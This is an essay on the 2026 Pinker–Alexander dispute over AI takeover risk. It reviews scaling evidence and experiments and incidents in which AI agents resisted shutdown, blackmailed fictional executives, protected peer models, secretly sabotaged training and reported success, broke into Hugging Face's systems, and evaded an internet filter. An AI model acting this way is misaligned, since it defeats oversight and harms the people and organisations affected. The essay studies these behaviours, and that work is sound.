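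*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay from Notes from the Circus, argues that describing intelligence as increasing linearly requires a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts, and that nobody has shown that intelligence has one. The objection is sound, but it concerns the size of the steps and hardly affects the order of the models.

Pinker has conceded part of this. He wrote in 2022 that the performance of very large networks had refuted his own intuitions. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news report based on The Decoder's coverage of his 2026 letter, he also admitted having underestimated how capable language models would become. But his main claim did not depend on the blunders persisting. In the same 2022 passage, he wrote that even if larger models avoided every blunder, this would not show that they were approaching general intelligence, "whatever that is". His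 theory was therefore consistent with the results but did not predict them.

### Intelligence as a quantity

Four years after his exchange with Aaronson, Pinker returned to the same disagreement in the first of four arguments in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker 2026). As Alexander quotes it, Pinker charged the doomers with treating intelligence as "a quantity of power" that people can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to smart humans and on to a superintelligence with perfect omniscience. He held that any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

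In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania, who sympathises with Pinker, suggested to him in an email discussion that arguments over g, and people's poor objections to it, had primed people to see intelligence as something real on a single scale that runs across species and on to machines. Like the projection argument, this explains why people might hold a belief but doesn't show that the belief is false.

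Alexander thought a simple argument was enough to answer the charge. He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will pass humans at some point. He granted that progress must level off eventually, but saw no reason to think it would do so just below the human level. He then offered evidence that intelligence does behave like a quantity.

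Part of it concerned animals. He cited Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland, who found that primate species often seen inventing new behaviour are also often seen using tools and learning from one another. He also cited a 2014 study by Evan MacLean and colleagues, who gave 36 species of mammals and birds two tests of self-control. Species with bigger brains did better, but because both tests measured self-control, the results provide little evidence about a general factor.

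His main evidence came from AI. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto looked for a few underlying dimensions that would reproduce the benchmark scores of dozens of publicly available language models. One dimension accounted for about 80 percent of the variation. Ten equally correlated tests would need correlations of about 0.78 to produce that share. In people, g usually accounts for less than half of the variation in test scores. Within a family of models, a model's position on the main dimension rose predictably with the computation used to train it. Two smaller dimensions, one separating reasoning from knowledge and the other reflecting arithmetic ability, accounted for most of the rest.

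Alexander also pointed to Epoch's index as a kind of IQ for machines. This is weaker evidence, because the index assumes that each model has a single capability. It would give each model one number even if different skills were barely related, and only a poor fit to the scores would reveal the problem. When Greg Burnham of Epoch looked for further dimensions in late 2025, he found, after general capability, a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at tasks that require acting over many steps and relatively weak at mathematics and vision.

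None of this shows that intelligence is a single mechanism. The models in Ruan and colleagues' study differ mostly in how much data and computation went into them, and more of both improves grammar, trivia and programming together, much as general fitness improves every event in the pentathlon. A thousand separate mechanisms inside the network, each improving with more training, would give the same result. Pinker asks, as a psychologist, what the parts are and how they work, and a factor that explains 80 percent of the variation in scores gives almost no information about that.

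But an argument about takeover doesn't require a single mechanism, only something that developers can increase and that raises most abilities when they do. Pinker had conceded in 2022 that horsepower "is a meaningful variable, but it doesn't explain how cars move". He was right, but a manufacturer who keeps raising horsepower will still get faster cars. Nobody can train a pentathlete a thousand times longer than anyone has trained before, whereas AI developers have repeatedly multiplied the computation they use and plan to continue.

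Alexander also cited a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size is not one thing. A snake is longer than a person but thinner, and some people are tall while others are fat. Yet people can see that a cruise ship is bigger than a person without a theory of size. The joke works because something that exceeds another thing on every dimension ranks higher overall, however anyone weights the dimensions. Comparisons are ambiguous only when each thing is ahead on some dimensions.

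This answers the claim that superintelligence is incoherent, but not the claim that nobody will build one, because the parody relies on readers already knowing that cruise ships exist. Alexander accepted that today's AI is "spiky", better than people at many things and worse at others, which makes the overall comparison ambiguous. He predicts that continued improvement will eventually lift even its weakest skills above the human level. The 80 percent factor gives this some support, but it comes from tests that researchers can write down and mark by the thousand. It is much weaker evidence about managing people for a year or repairing a machine that nobody has seen before.

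Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, commented on the 2022 exchange that graphs of ability against size nearly always use a logarithmic scale, so a model ten times bigger is somewhat better, not ten times better. He added that the cost of training grew roughly with the square of the size, so a model a hundred times bigger would cost ten thousand times as much. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has similarly written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Spending must therefore multiply to produce steady gains, and scaling could reach a limit of money or electricity well before any limit on intelligence itself.

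Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay published in November. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, awarded him a point "for calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir", and asked of Alexander's machine, "Smarter at what?" For a takeover, the relevant skills would be planning, persuasion, and breaking into and defending computer systems, along with enough science and engineering to do without human help. Pinker's remaining defence, that knowledge comes only from observation and experiment, protects people better against some of these skills than others. New weapons or factories would take time in laboratories and on building sites, but an attacker on a computer network can try something, see the result and try again within seconds.

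## What AI systems have done when power would help them

In 2015 Pinker thought an intelligent system would have no reason to want to disable its safeguards. Nobody could test this at the time, because no program could plan well enough to notice a safeguard and work around it. Since 2025 researchers have tested it on AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by running programs, reading files and sending messages. Some agents have resisted being shut down, blackmailed fictional managers and, in July 2026, broken into a real company's computers, though it is harder to establish why they did so.

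### Maths problems and an off switch

The simplest test comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

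Thorstad doesn't find this surprising. Like Russell's coffee robot, the models had a task, and nobody had given them any reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

Palisade then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When the instruction said that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted in 2 percent of runs. Models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where a developer gives a model standing directions, than when it came from the user. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent under one of the stricter prompts.

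Palisade considered two explanations for why models resisted shutdown, a tendency to try to survive and ambiguity in the instructions, and thought that neither could fully explain it. Models resisted more often when Palisade told them they would never run again, which supports the first explanation.

Thorstad doubts that the results show much about the risk of catastrophe. Nothing harmful was at stake in the maths problems, the study used a single task, and with the instruction in place, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4.

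### What Google DeepMind found in the same test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their answers, built a close copy of Palisade's test to run on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team ran each version 1,000 times and used a stricter measure of compliance than Palisade's. The model counted as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, knowing that this would shut it down. Stopping to read a file first counted as a failure.

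| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; nothing about allowing shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Complying matters more than the problems, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown only after all answers are in | 100% |

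OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. A thousand runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and the team didn't claim that its wording would work everywhere.

The team also read the reasoning that Gemini wrote before acting. Whenever the model failed to comply after being warned to, it had written that it needed to finish its main task or avoid losing its work. In 33 percent of the failures in the first version and 89 percent in the second, it also wondered whether getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. The researchers concluded that the test showed a risk of accidents from unclear instructions and gave little evidence that models pursue an agenda of their own. They said a mild preference for survival might exist but be too weak to detect in such a noisy test.

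Their results count strongly against a desire to survive for its own sake, because a model with that desire should have resisted when threatened with being wiped. They count much less against instrumental convergence, which implies that a machine resists only while resistance helps it. In the inequality for the coffee robot, *p* × *V* > *c* + *k*, *V* is the value of the unfinished task, so it is zero if the shutdown comes after the answers are in. An instruction that shutdown takes priority acts like a large penalty *k*. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts compliance in both cases.

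A critic made a similar objection under the post, arguing that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence but cared more, for now, about explicit instructions. One of the investigators replied that the idea has two forms. In the narrow form, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the task the model has just received. In the general form, training gives a model a standing tendency to preserve itself, whatever the task. He thought the narrow form explained everything they had seen. The critic answered that there is no separate general form, since a model only has to think harder to notice that the same reasoning applies to more and more tasks.

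They agreed about the data and disagreed about what later models will do. Either way, the narrow form is enough to answer Pinker's question. But the result also supports Pinker's separate argument that a clever machine would work out what people mean. Unlike the coffee robot, which knows what its owner wants and doesn't care, Gemini seems to have been unsure which of two instructions its user cared about more, and it complied every time once it knew.

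### Blackmail in a fictional office

Confusion about priorities can't explain the best-known experiment, which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described in *Agentic Misalignment* in June 2025. The researchers gave each model control of a fictional company's email account. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon. Many of the sixteen models tested threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

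Adding direct instructions against such behaviour cut the blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent in the office test, whereas Google DeepMind had reached zero in the maths test. The LessWrong post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* compares the two results. The model in the maths test had to guess which order took priority, but no reading of the orders in the office test permitted blackmail, and models often wrote that it was wrong before doing it.

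The blackmail is also hard to explain as a means to a goal. In an earlier version of the scenario, which Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude 4, the replacement would, according to the emails, share Claude's values and be more capable. Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs. Bostrom's agent wants its goal achieved and doesn't mind which system achieves it, so it should have welcomed a more capable successor with the same values. The model might have distrusted the emails, but a character who doesn't want to be replaced fits the result better.

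In other versions of the office scenario, the models' behavior does look instrumental. When the researchers removed the threat of replacement and left only a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new plans, some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor.

Blackmail is control by threat, so these models used the alpha male's method whatever lay behind it.

### How contrived were the scenarios?

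The researchers designed the office scenario to make blackmail the obvious choice, giving the model few other options and placing the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of emails. Anthropic reported in its system card that when Claude Opus 4 had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as writing to plead with the people in charge. The company also said it knew of no such blackmail in real use.

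Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes, ran too few controls and described the animals in human terms. Their criticism is close to Pinker's, but it concerns experiments, so better experiments can address it.

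Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This counts against the most common complaint about such experiments, that models know they are in a test and play along. The Jerusalem Post described the same pattern in other companies' models. The figures don't show that belief caused the difference, since a model that is playing out a story may write that the situation is real as part of the story.

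A second Google DeepMind study gives the sceptics firmer support. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), scheming or sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when the researchers removed language that stressed the importance of the model's goal. The researchers said businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

The 96 percent figure can't be used to estimate how often an office assistant will blackmail anyone. It does show that a model with the skill and opportunity for blackmail can also develop a motive. Pinker himself wants engineers to test a system hard before they trust it, which requires them to invent situations that haven't happened yet.

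### The tests of 2026

The office experiment used one scenario, while InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, uses 76. These written scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. A second language model judges whether each answer contains reasoning toward such behaviour. Yufei He's team reported more such reasoning in models that had gone through heavy reinforcement learning, which fits the idea that rewarding results teaches models to seek whatever helps achieve them.

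In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) checked this by testing OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have released many intermediate versions, at several stages of its training. The model gave instrumental answers to 25 percent of the scenarios after learning from example answers, 38 percent after training on people's preferences, and 46 percent early in reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems. The figure then fell to 12 percent in the finished model. In a larger version of the model, it was 36 percent at the first stage and 22 percent at the end.

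The fall counts against the simple idea that more reinforcement learning means more power-seeking. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training on problems with checkable answers may narrow a model's behaviour and give it no open-ended reason to seek power. But the measurements are rough. The peak represents 35 flagged scenarios and the final figure nine, and the confidence interval for the finished model runs from 5 to 20 percent. When a second model judged the same answers, the two judges agreed on only 55 percent of them at the peak, while judges who each flagged 46 percent at random would agree on about half. The benchmark also measures what a model writes about a story, which may differ from what it would do.

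In one of two further 2026 studies that let models act, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether a model would protect another model from being shut down. Fortune reports that in 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had worked well with. Song, one of the researchers, said their prompts didn't mention the importance of the model's task, so the explanation that worked for self-preservation doesn't obviously work here. Keeping another model running also wouldn't help a model complete its own task.

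The other study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), is the successor to the blackmail experiments. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent on a fictional project to remove the internal features connected with introspection from an AI system. According to the project's records, the agent has objected that this would leave the system unable to say that it withdraws consent, and the project lead has overruled the agent and restricted what it may post. In the run that Lynch and colleagues present in detail, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the training have no effect, reported it as a success, and admitted what it had done only when the lead asked direct questions.

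Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did. But open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6 delayed or altered the work without permission in 13 runs and told the team each time.

The researchers warn against ranking models by these figures. They had searched for scenarios that would go wrong and had tuned this one partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Twenty runs is also a small sample, since a model that sabotaged one run in ten would still have about a 12 percent chance of sabotaging none of them. In 12 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model, but it hid its sabotage at about the same rate in its other runs.

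Here the apparent motive was a moral objection. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 discovered that its user was cheating his investors and warned them in writing after he had told it to stop acting. Many people would approve of the warning, but in both cases a machine overrode the person in charge because it judged that person wrong. Pinker assumes in his question that only a tyrant would want to do this, but a conscientious machine with bad judgement, or with good judgement that people can't check, might do it too.

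### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

The largest real incident began during a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, which OpenAI was running in July 2026. Each agent had to break into a program using one particular flaw. For an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs, the flaw couldn't be used to break in, so agents assigned those programs had no legitimate way to pass. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

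According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the benchmark was scored.

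The investigators took 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had an AI model tag the reasons each had given. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
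| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 percent had the scorer as their main motive and about 30 percent had solutions or other agents' records, so OpenAI's first account was partly right. METR didn't have time to check the tags carefully and warned that the tagging model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

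The agents had already worked out the answers that would pass their tests, but they withheld them because they believed a scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained its answer the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers.

This is the clearest real example of instrumental convergence so far. Nobody had asked the agents to collect credentials or gain access to another company's systems. They sought these because they might help with a goal as ordinary as passing a test. METR found that agents often joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, hoping to find something interesting. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. A few considered telling a human what other agents were doing, but none did.

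Self-preservation, the other standard instrumental goal, was much weaker. Agents repeatedly agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. One agent with a very large budget left thought it had already spoiled its own chance of passing, and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Pinker had offered the honeybee, which dies for its colony, as proof that intelligent systems needn't try to stay alive. These agents behaved rather like his bees, and their sacrifices made them more dangerous because the group learned things no single agent could have found out.

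A wish to pass its own test doesn't easily explain why each agent was willing to help the others. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to cooperate in some settings. METR didn't investigate this because it had agreed with OpenAI not to examine the effects of training or whether the agents would have done worse harm.

In METR's account, one agent became a coordinator and for a time sent out about a tenth of all assignments. It had inherited another agent's notes and had a far larger budget than most, and the others followed its suggestions because it seemed to know what it was doing. METR describes nothing like a contest for rank. In Henrich and Gil-White's terms for people, this looks more like prestige than dominance, although some agents pressed reluctant ones hard to sacrifice their runs.

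### Motives learned from human writing

The projection argument treats evolution as the only source of a lust for power, but a language model might also acquire one from the text it is trained on. To predict what an ambitious man in a novel will do next, the model has to capture something of how ambitious men behave. Developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. In situations that this later training doesn't cover, the model may fall back on whatever character the earlier text suggests.

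Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that this was largely what had happened in the blackmail tests. They first considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, but found instead that most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary conversation, with hardly any examples of an agent using tools. When put in charge of an office, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. It had probably learned those expectations from science fiction. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a summary in which Anthropic blames "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

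Their evidence comes from training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on invented stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of the stories was about blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in the tests reduced the average rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

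A remedy that works doesn't establish the cause, however. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests the cause more directly by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from the start on text with different amounts of discussion about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. The experiment shows that text about AI can shape a model's behaviour, but because the models were small and the researchers added the documents on purpose, it doesn't show how much existing text has done so.

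Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a test had a name other than Claude. They took this as a sign that the model had stopped acting as its trained character. But they would have seen the same result if the model's wish to resist came from reasoning about goals and only its restraint depended on the name.

Imitation and instrumental reasoning are also hard to separate because people have written down such reasoning. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 turns on the astronauts because they plan to disconnect it, which it thinks would endanger the mission. A model that imitates HAL is imitating an argument like Omohundro's.

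The Next Web (2026) wrote that, on one reading, the influence of fiction is the simplest possible explanation. It is also a convenient one for a company judging its own product, and it doesn't easily extend to the Hugging Face case. Fiction rarely shows agents breaking into a company to learn how their test is scored, or robots volunteering to be shut down for the sake of their peers. Training that rewards high scores is a likelier source of an obsession with scorers, though METR couldn't test this.

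The imitation explanation partly supports Pinker. If models blackmail people because they were trained on frightening stories about AI, then those stories did project human motives onto machines, as he says, and better stories may help fix the problem. But it also means that projecting these motives onto machines can cause machines to act on them. A model doesn't need testosterone or primate ancestry to behave like an alpha male if it was trained on enough writing about alpha males, and people have produced such writing for thousands of years.

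### Which explanation fits which result

The experiments that changed one thing at a time give the best evidence of why a model acted as it did. A model that resists shutdown as a means to a goal should stop resisting once the task is over, and shouldn't resist replacement by a successor that shares its goal. A model that plays a character who fears replacement should resist even that successor, and might keep resisting despite clear orders.

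| Result | As a means to a goal | As imitation of human characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini complies once the maths is finished | Fits | Poor fit |
| Claude Opus 4 blackmails to stop a successor with the same values | Poor fit | Fits |
| Agents seek credentials and the scorer's code to pass a test | Fits | Poor fit |
| Gemini 3 Flash protects a model it worked well with | Poor fit | Fits, as loyalty |
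| Agents end their own runs to help others | Fits only if their own task is lost | Possible, as loyalty |
| OLMo gives fewer instrumental answers late in training | Counts against the simple version | Neither for nor against |

Some results fit neither explanation well. Google DeepMind found confusion in Gemini's reasoning that was partly a misunderstanding of what the user wanted, which requires no motive beyond a wish to be helpful. The cooperation at Hugging Face may be a habit from training that carried over to a situation where nobody wanted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage could come from imitating people who defy orders on principle or from values its developers tried to teach it, and Lynch and colleagues don't determine which.

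Experiments of this kind may never happen for the one large real incident. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of an unreleased research model. METR couldn't query that model, and OpenAI says it has since deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted its own researchers' access.

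## The letters of 2026: Pinker and Scott Alexander

Scott Alexander is the pen name of a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, the successor to *Slate Star Codex*. In April 2025 he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project with two endings, in one of which a superintelligence exterminates humanity. He and Pinker agree about most other things.

Pinker and Alexander's quarrel began in September 2026, when human extinction was in the news. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's Newsnight that this estimate was "not unreasonable".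 Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* called it odd that a junior researcher's resignation caused such a panic, since Bostrom and Hawking had given the same warning years before.

### A duel declined

Alexander lost patience with Pinker's social media posts on the subject. On 20 September he wrote on X, "I think you've done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous," and offered to debate him anywhere, at any time. According to the podcaster Liron Shapira, the stakes were $5,000 against $1,000.

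In a second post that day, Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or helping others say, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that the public should laugh them out of the room.

Pinker answered in Quillette on 26 September, comparing himself to a duellist who fires into the ground to end the matter. He wrote that formal debates with an audience vote reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward zingers and "engage the psychology of dominance". He had taken part in only one, alongside the science writer Matt Ridley, and recalled that their opponent Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Like Alexander, he favoured bets, but he thought people should bet on predictions that someone can check, not on which speaker an audience prefers.

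Pinker apologised for any offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and said he had never called him paranoid. He stood by the word "preposterous" for most doom scenarios, starting with the paperclip maximiser, arguing that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

Alexander replied on 6 October. He agreed that live debates are a poor way to find the truth, but said he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable" and California law forbade him to challenge anyone to a duel. He wanted to read Pinker's words to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. He promised to deal with the arguments first and with Pinker's honour afterwards.

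Pinker defended the arguments in his books and essays, but Alexander was angry about posts. A person can write careful essays and still pass on unfair jokes about people he disagrees with, so Pinker's defence of the essays doesn't answer the complaint about the posts.

Pinker used Alexander's "Really? Really?" as the heading for the first part of his long November essay in Quillette. The essay's title comes from Tom Lehrer's cheerful song about nuclear war.

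### What Pinker now concedes

Besides his admission about language models, Pinker acknowledged in his September letter that he hadn't expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly, according to IT之家's summary of The Decoder's report. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the race had come from the group that warned about the risks.

The admission about recklessness damages an argument he made in 2018. He had called stories of badly designed machines self-refuting because they needed builders who were both brilliant and foolish. If he now accepts that brilliant engineers work for reckless companies, that combination is no longer absurd. He can still say that no company would hand over control of the universe, and that an embarrassing release is far from one that ends the world. But how far companies would go depends on competition and law as well as the common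 sense of engineers.

He listed bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents as dangers to take seriously. His remedies were careful safety engineering, independent oversight, accountability and human control.

The last danger on Pinker's list, unconstrained agents, is in tension with premise 3 of the projection argument, that takeover scenarios need machines with a drive to dominate. People worry about an unconstrained agent because it may do harm in the course of an ordinary task, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. If Pinker takes that danger seriously, he accepts that a machine can break into systems and gather access without an alpha male's motives. In that case, he and Alexander disagree about how far such behaviour could go.

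### Whether the projection argument survives

The letter repeats Pinker's 2018 argument that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. According to IT之家, The Decoder's report applied this argument to the paperclip maximiser. That may conflate two arguments Pinker kept separate in 2018, since a paperclip maximiser has no wish to dominate anyone. His objection to that scenario has usually been that nobody would build a machine that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences.

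According to Robbins, Alexander answers that objection by arguing that a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended, because training may generalise wrongly or reward a shortcut. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the first kind of failure in 2022. They trained a program on a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin, which was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end of the level. It could still jump over obstacles, but it had learned the wrong goal. Its training score didn't reveal this, because both goals earned the same reward.

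The example weakens Pinker's comparison with cars and food processors. Engineers fit a guard to a food processor because they know what the blade is for. Langosco and colleagues had not chosen "run to the right" as a goal, so they had no reason to limit it. Testing with the coin in other places did reveal the mistake. This supports Pinker's faith in testing, provided the testers think to try a situation where the two goals lead to different behavior.

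Alexander's point explains how a machine could come to have a bad goal, but not why it would seek power. He needs instrumental convergence to explain that. Robbins's account of the quarrel covers intelligence, the odds of extinction, unintended goals, the machines' need for chips and electricity, their possible suffering, and regulation, but not instrumental convergence.

Pinker opened his November essay with a passage from the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. In that ending, a system called Consensus-1 spreads factories and solar panels over the prairies and icecaps, then finds the surviving humans "too much of an impediment" and kills them with biological weapons. The scenario may be wildly improbable, and Pinker quotes it because he thinks a plain reading is enough to show that. But his projection argument gives no reason to think it improbable, because Consensus-1 kills people for being in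 the way, not out of the desire for dominance that he argues people project onto machines.

### Who holds the plug

In 2018, Pinker called a machine without human cooperation a brain in a vat. In the new exchange, by Robbins's account, he argued that a machine that depends on people for chips and electricity has a reason not to destroy them. Alexander replied that people will hand the power over.

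Dependence does protect people while it lasts. A system that killed the engineers at its power stations would soon stop running, as a sensible planner would know. For this reason, Consensus-1 kills people only after it has its own factories and solar panels. So the argument from chips and electricity holds only until machines can run a supply chain by themselves, including mining, refining, chipmaking and repairs. Pinker has good reason to think that this is far harder than writing software.

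In Alexander's reply, machines can gain control without seizing it. A firm lets a system run its warehouse, then its purchasing, then its factory, because each step saves money and makes sense by itself. People could take these jobs back only if someone still knew how to do them and the firm could survive against rivals that kept the machines. Pinker's argument relies on human control, so it assumes that people will keep wanting to pay for it.

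Pinker's proposals in November, according to Robbins, included liability and payment for harm. Liability works well for the kind of damage the Hugging Face agents did, because the victim can still make a claim and the company can pay it. The incentive liability gives a company to prevent harm weakens as the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth, since a bankrupt company can't lose any more, and it disappears if the harm would leave nobody to sue. Alexander wants limits on computing power. In June he had also called for better AI safety research and international agreements to slow development, according to IT之家.

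Robbins concluded that the two men agree the technology is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. That slightly overstates their agreement, because by her own account Alexander sees only two futures, one in which safety research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours.

They also disagreed about whether machines can suffer, a question that doesn't affect the risk of takeover. Robbins reports that Pinker called concern for the suffering of machines "depraved" and that Alexander cited a "pain vector" inside a model. Such a vector is a pattern of activity inside the network that researchers link with a concept, often by comparing the network's activity on text about that concept with its activity on other text. Alexander compared the doubters to the surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic. The comparison is a fair warning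 about confident denials, but infants have nerves and brains like those of adults who can report pain, and a language model doesn't. A pattern linked with the word "pain" might show only that the model has learned how people write about pain.

### Was there plenty of time?

In 2015 Pinker wrote that AI progress was slow and that there would be "plenty of time" to learn from systems introduced in small steps. By the end of 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about both claims.

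Pinker's remark that human-level AI was always 15 to 25 years away would, counted from 2015, put it between 2030 and 2040. Nothing has refuted that range, and many people who worry about AI would be relieved if it were right. But Pinker admits that the pace of progress has surprised him, and it may be rising. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (Business Times, 2026) reported that in early November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year earlier. More computing power couldn't explain this, and METR attributed it to AI helping to improve the models. The AI Futures Project then brought its forecast forward by five months.

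Speed matters because safeguards take time to build. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a safeguard that takes a year to design must contain systems that can complete tasks eight times as long as the systems available when the design began could.

AI companies did learn from small steps, though often after something had gone wrong. Singal points out in *Will AI Kill You?* that OpenAI didn't notice its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. After its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training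 environments for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

On 20 September, the day Alexander issued his challenge, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use. Eight days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

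Part of this record supports Pinker. The companies found faults, stopped and, in one case, gave up a valuable release. OpenAI was able to stop a training run when it wanted to. In these cases, he was right to expect that systems would fail on a survivable scale and that people could then intervene.

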